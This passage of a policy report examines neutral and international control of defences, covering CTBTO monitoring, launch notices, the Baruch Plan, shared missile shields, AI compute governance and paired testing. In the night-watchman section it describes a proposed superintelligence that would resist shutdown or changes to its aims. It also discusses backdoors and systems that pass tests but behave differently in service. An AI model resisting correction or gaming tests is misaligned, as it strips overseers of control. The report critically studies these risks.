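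Designers of automated systems can learn more from how counterbalancing works than from the exact rates. De Bruin found that it defeats coups less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate than by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, since the new rulers might disband their force. Because interceptors have no such motive, dividing them between two commands will stop a coup only if people in each command can refuse an order and keep their own batteries working.

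Rival air defences would also extend the risk of civil war to the airspace over the capital, where each might shoot down the other's aircraft. De Bruin's evidence is about separate armed forces and doesn't show that requiring several approvals within one force has the same effect. A government that wants a check on its air defence should therefore divide the approvals for one system before it considers building a second.

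## Sharing warning data between rival states

Rival states can check each other's alarms without sharing command of any weapon. They exchange warning data (sensor data and analysis that show a launch, an explosion or an intrusion), and each government decides alone how to respond. This requires less of them than any other neutral arrangement, because no state has to trust a rival with an interceptor. Even so, governments have rejected or abandoned most of the schemes they have considered. Two have lasted for decades: a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions, and an agreement by the United States and Russia to warn each other before launching long-range missiles.

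### From a tremor to a bulletin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, but a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network that the treaty calls for. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations met its technical standards at the end of 2025, as did 14 of the 16 laboratories. The network spans 89 countries.

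| Type of station | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground, reported continuously | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Waves in the ground, reported on request | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

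Suppose a country sets off a nuclear device in a tunnel. Seismic stations record the shock and send their data to Vienna with a time stamp and a digital signature, so that anyone can detect tampering. Software finds the signals at each station and groups those that came from the same event. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, members receive a first automatic list of events after one hour, based on data from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. A second list, after four hours, adds data from the auxiliary and infrasound stations. A third, after six hours, adds data that arrived late. Analysts then check the results by hand and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days.

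Shock waves can suggest an explosion but can't prove that it was nuclear. Proof requires radioactive particles or gas, and the wind may take weeks to carry these to a station. Analysts need about three more days to examine a sample. They then run weather models backwards to estimate where the material came from.

In 2025 the members' technical experts approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, as the new starting point for the analysts' review. It processes the signals from the whole network together and computes the most likely set of events, which the analysts then correct.

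Every CTBTO member state has the right to all the raw data as well as the bulletins. A government with its own seismologists can therefore repeat the analysis, and the CTBTO gives free software and training to governments that have none. The treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to the member states.

The CTBTO's head, Floyd (2026), writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that the network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, including the smallest. It did so without help from North Korea, which has never signed the treaty. But North Korea announced those tests, so they are a better check of the sensors than of the network's ability to catch a country hiding a test. The network can identify an explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, which is roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb and half the 1,000 tonnes its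 designers had aimed for.

### Why Vienna gives no verdict

The CTBTO supplies only measurements, so rival states can use the same data while they disagree about what the data mean. If its staff could declare a country guilty of testing, every government would have a reason to fight over who held those jobs, and the accused country might stop paying its dues or switch off the stations on its territory. Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty in November 2023, but Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that it was still operating 32 monitoring facilities and sending their data to Vienna.

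This restraint has a drawback, which became clear in February 2026, when a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) compares two statements Floyd made that month. On 6 February he said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. On 17 February, CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne limit, so the data alone could not establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the first could easily have concluded that the organisation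 had cleared China. A neutral monitor should state its detection limit whenever it reports finding nothing.

Independent experts at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also couldn't confirm or refute the charge. They found a small signal with strong compressional waves, which explosions tend to produce, but an earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station records it.

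DiNanno alleged that China had muffled its explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities. Liang cites a 2012 review by the US National Academies, which found that this method would reduce the apparent size of an explosion in rock by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-tonne test would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. At a known test site, comparing new recordings with those of past explosions may reveal a blast of a few tonnes, but proving what caused a tremor is harder than detecting it.

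Inspectors can visit the site of a suspicious event only once the treaty is in force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it, but nine of the 44 have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Even with the treaty in force, inspectors would only gather evidence. A council of member states would decide what had happened and could refer the case to the UN Security Council, according to CTBTO's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

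The signals were so weak that an honest verdict from Vienna would have been "unknown", so the lack of inspections did more harm in this dispute than the lack of a verdict. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Russia says it will test only if the United States does so first. An accusation that nobody can resolve may help to start the tests the network is meant to deter.

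Governments could fill part of the gap without waiting for the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) urges the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites to show that they aren't carrying out small explosions. Campaigners suggested this in 2005, but some governments called it premature. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, so there are people with the skills to carry one out, though they lack the legal power.

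### Who pays for the stations

CTBTO members pay according to the United Nations' scale, under which the largest economies pay the most. The two largest contributors are the United States and China, and the United States is China's accuser in the dispute over the 2020 tremors.

The organisation's budget was $139.3 million in 2025, and members froze it at that level for 2026 and 2027. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the 2027 budget will buy about 6 per cent less than the 2025 one did. Payments have also slowed. By the end of 2025 members had paid 84.3 per cent of that year's dues in dollars, compared with 95.4 per cent a year earlier, and only 104 of the 187 had paid in full. The EU (2026) expressed concern in May about the freeze's effect on station upkeep, and asked the organisation to share contingency plans in case members still didn't pay.

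A shortage of money can also make the network less even-handed. Each host country has to maintain its own auxiliary seismic stations, and several poorer countries have struggled to do so. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have paid for some of the repairs. Without this help, coverage would deteriorate first around the poorest host countries, even if nobody intended it.

### Warning a rival before a launch

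In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crew.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to warn each other about their own missile launches. Under the terms described in *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and states the date, launch area and impact area. The notices pass between permanent offices in Washington and Moscow. Each notice covers four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. Neither side reveals what its satellites and radars can see, because it reports only its own plans.

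A notice helps by changing the probability that a launch is hostile. Suppose a radar crew would normally give a certain kind of launch a 20 per cent chance of being an attack. Rivals send accurate notices for 98 per cent of harmless launches, and an attacker would send a false one 10 per cent of the time. If the launch matches a notice, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 2.5 per cent.

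Without a matching notice, the same calculation gives about 92 per cent. A forgotten notice causes more alarm the more reliably countries send them. Any such agreement therefore needs a telephone line that officers can use at once to ask about an unannounced launch. It must also ensure that notices reach the crews who watch the screens.

The 1988 agreement still appears to be working. The US State Department wrote in April 2025 that the agreement remained in force independently of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026. Russia said it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023. It also warned Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024, although the Kremlin said that the agreement didn't cover that missile and that the warning came only about 30 minutes ahead. Most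 of the records are confidential, so Alberque and colleagues rely partly on the lack of complaints from either side to infer that both still comply. This inference is reasonable but not strong, since a government might have reasons to keep quiet about a missed notice.

Similar agreements have worked less well elsewhere. In 2005, India and Pakistan agreed to give each other 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, and each has since complained of not receiving notices. The roughly 150 members of the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct, which dates from 2002, are asked to announce missile and space launches. Russia stopped sending notices under the code in 2008, partly because the United States wasn't sending any. The United States began sending them in 2010, hoping Russia would resume. China has never joined, but it notified the United States and other countries before it tested an intercontinental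 missile over the Pacific in 2024.

### The joint centre that nobody built

A launch notice depends on the sender's honesty. In September 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced a plan to go further and share what their early warning systems detected. FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)* describes a successful trial over the 1999–2000 new year, when the United States and Russia ran a temporary joint centre in Colorado Springs amid fears that the date change would make computers fail.

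Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow on 4 June 2000. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have staffed it day and night, with 62 more Russians in support. For each ballistic missile, they would have exchanged the time and area of launch, the missile's general class and direction, and the time and area of impact. The first phase would have covered intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. By the third, the centre would have covered any ballistic missile with a range or peak altitude above 500 kilometres, along with some launches by other countries. If a research rocket had again alarmed a Russian crew, officers in Moscow could have checked within minutes what the American sensors showed.

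Talks on implementing the agreement stalled in 2001, when President George W. Bush took office and gave missile defence priority over the centre. The two governments also argued about funding, taxes and liability for accidents. Russia refused to carry out a related agreement on launch notices while the United States pursued missile defences in Europe. The Obama administration reopened the talks, but both sides abandoned them after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

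Disagreement over missile defence was probably a bigger obstacle to the Moscow centre than taxes and liability. A permanent centre would have implied that the two governments could cooperate on missile warning while one of them built defences that the other considered a threat. The same governments had opened the Colorado centre within about 16 months of the first announcement, because both wanted it for the night of the year 2000 rollover.

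### NATO, Russia and one shared picture

NATO and Russia ran into the same dispute ten years later. At a summit in Lisbon in November 2010, they agreed to explore cooperation on missile defence, and NATO later proposed two joint centres. One would have combined both sides' radar and satellite data into a single picture of any missile in flight. Officers at the other would have coordinated plans, while each side kept its own interceptors.

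Russia objected that NATO's interceptors might one day weaken its nuclear deterrent. It wanted a legally binding promise that they would never target Russian missiles, and preferred a joint defence in which each side would protect its own sector. The United States refused to accept legal limits on its defences, and NATO would not make its members' protection depend on Russia. The centres would have exchanged only data and plans, but Russia had little reason to improve a defence it wanted to restrict. The talks had collapsed by 2014.

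NATO and Russia shared data on air traffic through the Cooperative Airspace Initiative, which they declared operational in 2011. The project combined data on aircraft from Bodø in Norway, Ankara, Kaliningrad, Murmansk and Rostov-on-Don, and centres in Warsaw and Moscow shared the resulting picture. Each year from 2011 to 2013, the two sides practised tracking and intercepting a hijacked airliner, a threat that worried them equally. The project had no known problems with its data, but it ended in 2014 because Russia had annexed Crimea.

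### France's satellite agency

In May 1978, French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed at the United Nations that the sensors be given to an International Satellite Monitoring Agency belonging to neither superpower. The agency would have checked compliance with arms agreements and watched areas in crisis.

A UN group of experts reported in 1981 that the agency was technically feasible and that international law did not prohibit it. The group estimated the agency's yearly cost at well under 1 per cent of world arms spending. The agency could have started by interpreting images from other countries' satellites, then built its own ground stations to receive them directly, and finally launched its own satellites.

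The United States and the Soviet Union declined to support the proposed satellite monitoring agency. They already had spy satellites and preferred to verify their agreements themselves, and the agency would have given every other country some of the same knowledge. Its first stage needed images that came mostly from these two countries, so they could block it by not supplying any. The Soviet Union proposed a similar agency in 1988, but that plan failed too.

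Western European countries later opened a satellite centre in Spain, which now belongs to the European Union and serves allies rather than rivals. The first stage would be easier today, because companies sell images that only spy satellites could have taken in 1978. However, those companies could withhold the images.

### How shared data can mislead

It is easier and safer for a government to withhold data than to falsify it. In August 2019, an accident at a Russian missile test range released radiation. Within days, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to the nuclear test-ban treaty organisation in Vienna, and a Russian official said that supplying it was voluntary. Digital signatures can't prevent this, because they only protect data that a station sends. The best protection is to have overlapping stations in other countries and let every member state see when a station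 stops reporting.

States can use launch notices to check a rival's early warning data. If Russia has announced a missile test, it knows what American sensors should report. A late, missing or inaccurate report would give Russia reason to trust other American reports less. This check can't show whether a partner would be honest during a real attack, when it would have much more to gain by lying.

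Sharing data can also reveal what a sensor can do. If American officers report a Russian launch 40 seconds after ignition, Russia learns how quickly American satellites detect launches. If they report nothing, Russia may have found a gap in their coverage. The planned centre in Moscow would have limited this risk by sharing general missile classes and areas instead of raw measurements. But less precise data are less useful to a crew that has five minutes to identify a missile.

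Another solution is to build a sensor that can't watch either partner. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), a joint study with Russian scientists, discusses a radar on a platform in the Caspian or Black Sea, facing south towards Iran. It would add new information because it would see missiles from a different angle than existing radars. The study judged the idea premature because it required far more trust than the two governments had in each other.

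Sharing data can also lead to common-cause failure. If two rivals rely on the same feed, one error could make both mistake a research rocket for an attack, and each might take the other's alarm as confirmation. States should therefore use shared data to check their own sensors, not to replace them.

Even the test ban network is somewhat vulnerable to shared errors, because analysts in Vienna all start from the output of one program and many poorer countries use software that the CTBTO gave them. Access to the raw data protects against such errors only if some members analyse it with different methods.

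### What the lasting arrangements have in common

| Arrangement | Source of the data | Caught up in the missile defence dispute? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 launch notices | Each side's own plans | No | Still in use |
| Test ban monitoring | Sensors built for the purpose | No | Running, though the treaty isn't in force |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | Military early warning systems | Yes | Never built |
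| NATO–Russia missile data centres | Military early warning systems | Yes | Never built |
| NATO–Russia airspace project | Air traffic data | No | Ran from 2011 to 2014 |
| Satellite monitoring agency | National satellites, later its own | No | Never built |

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries tend to last, while broad and intrusive systems fail because their members' security interests differ. The test ban network doesn't fit that rule, because it has about 300 facilities and nearly every country has signed the treaty behind it. The two lasting arrangements may instead have survived because neither makes a country reveal what its military warning sensors can see or accept a rival's missile defences. The airspace project shows that avoiding the missile defence dispute isn't enough, since a quarrel about something else can still end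 the cooperation.

Six cases can't establish which features make a warning-sharing arrangement succeed. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with success and each arrangement has a 50 per cent chance of having it. The feature would still have a 2 in 64 chance, or about 3 per cent, of separating the successes from the failures perfectly. Someone who tried 20 unrelated features would have a 47 per cent chance of finding at least one that fitted. The cases also aren't independent, because Washington and Moscow were central to all six. None of them involved network intrusions, where sharing a warning may reveal a software flaw that the rival could exploit.

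The record still justifies trying the simplest design first. Two rivals could begin with notices of their own launches and a telephone line for questions, under an agreement that doesn't mention missile defence. If that arrangement lasted through a serious dispute, they could add sensors built for the purpose. They should leave military early warning data until last, because both attempts to set up permanent sharing of it failed.

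## Placing the defence itself under an international body

Rivals that share warning data still fire their own interceptors. Under some proposals, a common body would also control the response, or the factories and computers it depends on. No rivals have yet done this. To judge such a plan, a government can ask whether a strong member could leave the system or seize it, whether members could verify that it follows the agreed rules, and whether it could act when members disagree.

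### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its delegate Bernard Baruch offered to give them up. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) told a United Nations commission that there was no adequate defence against the bomb, so the plan aimed to control how countries made it. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and license the rest. It would control the world's uranium and run the plants that made bomb material. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives.

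This monopoly would have made inspection easier. Inspectors who found such a plant run by anyone else would not have had to work out what it was for, because only the Authority could lawfully run one.

Baruch wanted the plants spread around the world, so a host country could seize one. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan therefore relied on fast punishment, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto.

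The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he wanted to ban the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards, and refused to give up the veto. The Americans planned to keep their bombs until the controls worked. Each proposal would have left the other side exposed, and neither government changed its position. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption.

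Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviets also saw the plan as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly.

Removing the veto would also have achieved less than Baruch hoped, because punishing a great power against its will means war under any voting rule. Time's *Atomic Age* pointed out during the negotiations that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept the punishment.

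### Reagan's offer to share a shield

President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in 1983, was a programme to develop a shield against ballistic missiles, partly based in space. The Soviet Union feared that the United States might strike first and use the shield to stop the retaliation. In Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan offered the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a treaty to share the benefits of the defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles.

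Gorbachev didn't believe that the United States would share the technology. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he replied that the United States wouldn't even give the Soviet Union milk factories, and that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would abandon the project if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

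Reagan repeated the offer the next morning. He compared the shield to the gas masks that people kept after countries outlawed poison gas, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session. Gorbachev wanted both countries to keep SDI research in laboratories and to promise to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years. That 1972 treaty barred each side from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles. Reagan refused to give up SDI, and the summit ended without an agreement.

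Reagan's offer would have put very little under common control. Each country would presumably have run its own shield, and the Soviet one would have depended on American technology. An owner has far more reason to worry about a supplier's hidden changes when the supplier is the enemy the system is meant to stop. The Soviet Union would also have given up missiles it already had in return for technology that a later president might refuse to deliver.

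### The Global Protection System

In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told the Security Council that Russia was ready to "develop, then create and jointly operate" a global defence system in place of SDI (Podvig, 2000, *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*). By then American planners worried less about a deliberate attack than about an accidental or unauthorised launch, after several days in August 1991 when nobody was sure who controlled the Soviet nuclear forces.

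*Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (Savelyev, 1992) describes an approach close to official Russian policy. The United States and Russia would jointly control research and deployment and share command of the working systems. Neither could then build a strategic defence of its own, except perhaps at the single site that the ABM Treaty allowed.

In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (1992), President George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin agreed only to develop a concept for such a system. Savelyev, who wanted to scrap the treaty, greatly overstated their June agreement by writing that they would develop and deploy a jointly controlled system. Under the statement, a high-level group would explore an early warning centre, cooperation on defence technology and possible changes to treaties.

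That September the Americans proposed removing most of the ABM Treaty's limits and, in ten years, allowing defences in space. Podvig notes that the proposal included no cooperative measures, and thinks Russia probably disliked it. President Bill Clinton then redirected the American programme towards defence against shorter-range missiles. Podvig also says that the United States was never really interested in Russian technology, and that neither government was ready for the bureaucratic work of cooperation. The talks faded before the two sides had agreed whose officers would launch an interceptor.

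The ABM Treaty shows how easily a strong member can leave. It had no end date, but either side could withdraw with six months' notice. George W. Bush promised during his campaign to offer Russia amendments before withdrawing. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, his administration never did, and it announced its withdrawal in December 2001. If a joint shield had the same exit clause, the weaker partner might have six months to replace half of its defence.

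### A superintelligent night watchman

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman (2025) proposes giving the job to a machine that no country could overrule. He imagines the United States and China racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. To avoid a war over who gets there first, the leading powers would jointly build one ASI and limit it to keeping the peace. The proposal takes its name from the "night-watchman state", a government that does little more than protect people from violence and theft.

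The night watchman would have several duties:

- It would stop invasions, genocides and large biological attacks, and leave ordinary crime to national police.
- It would watch the world closely enough to detect these threats, while intruding as little as possible.
- It would block or audit any AI that could rival it. It would also keep improving itself, so that other AI systems could safely become more capable too.
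- It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed before it was built.
- It would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, using AI to make a dictatorship permanent, or extorting concessions in negotiations.

If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the night watchman would first warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia invaded anyway, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

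The major powers would first agree on a written specification of these duties. They would then need proof that the developers had trained the AI on that specification and had not added a backdoor. Neyman isn't sure complete transparency is possible, but thinks the powers might accept a process they mostly trusted.

Neyman suggests that a panel of people, AI systems or both could decide cases the specification doesn't settle, as a court would. Alternatively, the ASI could predict what a named panel would decide, or work out a fair bargain between the powers, weighted by their strength. A machine could apply the bargaining rule consistently, but small countries would lose most of the disputed cases.

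Changing the night watchman's duties, or retiring it, would require a consensus of the major powers. The specification wouldn't name those powers, because today's may no longer be major in a century. This is a better use of the veto than the UN Charter's, because a major power could block a change to the rules but not their enforcement against itself.

If the powers couldn't trust a single system, the United States and China could each build one. The Chinese system might oversee the United States and its allies while the American system oversaw everyone else. Another version would divide the work among three AIs, modelled on the separation of powers. One would decide what to do, a second would check that the decision was within the agreed duties, and a third would carry it out.

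### Objections to the night watchman

Taiwan is the hardest case for the specification. Neyman would prefer a rule against a Chinese invasion, but accepts that China might demand an exception before joining. One commenter on the proposal asked what would happen if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. Another doubted that any major nation would give up the option of invading as a last resort.

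Neyman anticipates this objection, arguing that the American states settled equally bitter disputes when they wrote the US Constitution because they all wanted a union. But one of their compromises protected the slave trade for twenty years, harming people who had no say in it, and the union still fell into civil war. An exception for Taiwan would similarly sacrifice the safety of people who might have no part in the negotiations.

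Powerful states rarely obey impartial judges, as another commenter pointed out, even though it is possible to find people with little stake in a dispute. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's ruling for Nicaragua in 1986, and China rejected an arbitration ruling on the South China Sea in 2016. A night watchman, unlike those tribunals, could enforce its rulings. States may be less willing to create it because they couldn't ignore a decision they disliked.

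The same commenter thought that impartial enforcement might be a bigger advantage than impartial judgment. An AI inspector could search a laboratory for biological weapons, report only on those, and then have its memory of everything else erased, whereas a human inspector can't be made to forget a trade secret. But the laboratory's owner would still need proof of the erasure.

The objection about permanent entrenchment is harder to answer. Neyman argues that the night watchman only keeps the peace, so people can decide everything else later, but keeping the peace also affects those decisions. Countries now negotiate knowing that war is possible if talks fail. Once the night watchman rules out war, the country that benefits from existing borders and property can refuse to negotiate. A consensus rule for amendments makes this worse, because that country may also be able to block any change.

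The overseer also needs oversight. Separate branches would help, as long as they didn't all share one model and any backdoors in it. With two national systems, each government could verify the one it built, but nobody has settled what happens when the systems disagree. If the American system moved to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system moved to stop the American one, they could start the war they were meant to prevent.

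The proposal also assumes that developers can make an ASI reliably follow its specification. If they can't, the major powers will have built a system that resists correction and outmatches every army.

### An international body for computing power

Under a 2026 proposal, an international body would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few facilities, develop AI there and monitor how members used it. Individual countries would keep the means to shut the computers down. The body could use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and disease. The body's early structure would copy the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority after the Second World War.

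If a member broke the rules, the body could cut it off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from much of its computing power. Each step would need more votes than the last. Members would also have two ways to check the body's power. About 30 per cent of them, acting together, could switch off computing facilities remotely. In an extreme case, a single country could bomb a facility, so the body would build its facilities far from cities.

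The remote switch makes it easy to stop a dangerous project, but it also gives power to blocs. Requiring several approvals prevents misuse only if the members decide independently. If the body has 20 members and six of them always follow the leader of their alliance, that leader can use the switch alone.

Bombing works as a last resort only if nobody can defend the facility. A host country with a good missile shield could seize the computers and shoot down the missiles meant to destroy them. The members would therefore have to limit missile defences around the facilities, which would revive the dispute that ended many earlier talks.

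Deciding where to put the computers raises the same difficulty Baruch faced. His scattered plants would have given many countries something to seize. A few large facilities would be easier to watch, but a host country that seized one would gain far more.

Hidden projects could also become easier to run. By the proposal's estimate, better algorithms may make the same chips about ten times as useful each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 in two years. The body would lower its size limit to keep up, so it would have to inspect ever smaller computing centres. Its power over ordinary companies and universities would grow even if its aims stayed the same.

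### Many defences without a centre

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the test of credible neutrality, would rather avoid a central protector. In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argues for speeding up work on technologies that make defence easier than attack, an approach he calls "d/acc". People who can defend themselves easily don't need a protector strong enough to dominate them. Such technologies include air filters that stop infections, early detection of new diseases and software with mathematical proofs of its security. A historical model is Switzerland, where the mountains helped people defend themselves and keep their own form of government.

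Buterin also polled his Twitter followers on whether they would prefer one group to monopolise advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years longer for it. He ran nine versions with different groups, including companies, governments and an international body, and a majority chose the delay every time. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that calling a monopoly international may not be enough to make people trust it.

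Decentralised defence suits computer networks and public health better than missile defence. A hospital can install secure software or air filters without asking anyone, and an attacker who defeats one hospital's defences doesn't automatically defeat the next. But a Patriot battery costs about a billion dollars, so most towns could never afford one. Poor places would go undefended even if nobody chose to exclude them. Many small defences, even taken together, also can't stop a large invasion.

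Buterin accepts that some dangers may need a shared shutdown mechanism. His follow-up essay in January 2025, *d/acc: one year later*, describes one for AI. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new authorisation every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's computers running while they stopped another's. This makes the mechanism more neutral than one that can target individual members. However, any one of the three bodies could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign, and a country that made its own chips could leave the mechanism out.

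### Leaving, verifying and acting

| Design | Can a strong member leave or seize it? | Can members verify its loyalty? | Can it act when members disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes, by seizing a plant on its territory | Partly, through inspection | Yes on paper, but punishing a great power means war |
| Reagan's shared shield | Yes, by withholding the technology | Hardly, if the technology comes from a rival | Yes, if each country runs its own shield |
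| Jointly run global shield | Probably, with a few months' notice | Partly, if both countries staff it | Never settled |
| Single night watchman | Not once it is running, if it works as planned | Only with much better methods than exist now | Yes |
| Two national night watchmen | Yes, each builder could seize its own | Each country can best check its own | They could block or fight each other |
| International computing body | Yes, if the host can defend the facility | Partly, through monitoring | A minority can stop it, but sanctions need votes |
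| Decentralised defences | Leaving harms others little, and there is no centre to seize | Each owner checks its own | Yes locally, but not together |

The single night watchman does best on the first and third questions, which makes the second especially important. If no member can leave or block its actions, nobody can correct a hidden loyalty that the inspectors missed. An international body's powers should therefore grow only as fast as its members' ability to verify it. Today that favours giving it powers to inspect and to stop rather than a power to fire.

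Rivals who still wanted to try a joint defence could limit it to accidental and unauthorised launches, which neither side wants. If the United States and Russia jointly ran 20 interceptors and fired two at each warhead, they could engage ten warheads. That would be enough for a single missile launched by mistake, but less than 1 per cent of a deliberate attack with 1,500 warheads. If the two crews disagreed, the interceptors would stay on the ground and neither country would be worse off than now.

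Podvig writes that Soviet leaders long rejected such offers because they believed no defence could stay limited. To address that fear, an agreement would have to fix the number and location of the interceptors and let each side count them. It would also have to keep the interceptors' software and radars separate from both countries' national defences, so that neither country could use the joint site to improve its own.

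## Testing, auditing and investigating for neutrality

An outsider can check an automated defence system before it enters service, while it runs, at regular intervals, and after it has harmed someone. Each check needs a different inspector and a kind of access the owner may be reluctant to give.

| Check | Who should do it | Access they need | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | A test office that the owner can't overrule | The finished software, a simulator and freedom to write new scenarios | The system decides differently when only the beneficiary or the nationality changes |
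| Records during use | The owner writes them and outside bodies hold proof of their contents | A fingerprint of each record soon after the system creates it | A gap, or a record that no longer matches its fingerprint |
| Periodic audits | An audit office that answers to the legislature | All records, the running software, the protected list and the signed costs of each mistake | Decisions don't match the signed rules, or nobody can explain a change |
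| Investigation after harm | A body outside the owner's chain of command, preferably from another country | Wreckage, sensor data, records and the crew | The evidence contradicts the owner's account |

### Paired tests

In a paired test, testers run the same attack twice, changing one fact the second time. Suppose they have a recording of a missile heading for a town that votes for the government. They make a copy in which the town votes for the opposition but has the same population and kinds of buildings. A neutral system will defend both towns or neither.

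To test whether a system is neutral about nationality, testers might take a case in which an airliner has strayed towards an air base and change the country it comes from. They need to see the system's estimate of the probability of a threat as well as its decision, because past records may justify a different probability but never a different threshold for acting.

If the software always gives the same output for the same input, a single pair with different decisions proves a breach. Some systems involve chance or human judgement, so testers have to count the differences over many pairs. Suppose they run 2,000 pairs and the decisions match in 1,960. In the other 40, the system defends only one of the two towns, and in 30 of those it defends the government's. A neutral system should split the 40 about evenly, and would produce a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10 in only about one in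 450 such tests.

Crews need paired tests as well. A crew that saw both versions would recognise the second, so testers should assign the versions to different crews at random.

Suppliers shouldn't see the test scenarios in advance, because they could tune the software to pass. Volkswagen went further by programming its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on the road. A defence system could also pass every test in a simulator and then behave differently in service, which is one reason to keep good records once it is in use.

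### How many trials are enough

A system that has never failed a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 engagements, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Live firings can't supply that many, so nearly all the trials have to be simulations. Twenty successful live interceptions in a row would show only that the failure rate was probably below 14 per cent.

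The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers create 30,000 scenarios by making small changes to the weather in 300 recordings. If the system handles every version of a recording the same way, they have effectively run only 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1 per cent. Random scenarios can also miss a bias that appears only in rare circumstances. If those circumstances arise in one scenario in 100,000, 30,000 random trials have about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one. Testers should add many rare cases where favouritism would matter most, such as an attack on two cities when there are interceptors for only one.

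Every software update restarts the count of trials, because the earlier ones tested a different system. Repeating the automated trials need not take long. At one second per simulation, 30,000 trials take a little over eight hours on one computer.

### What happened to the Pentagon's test office

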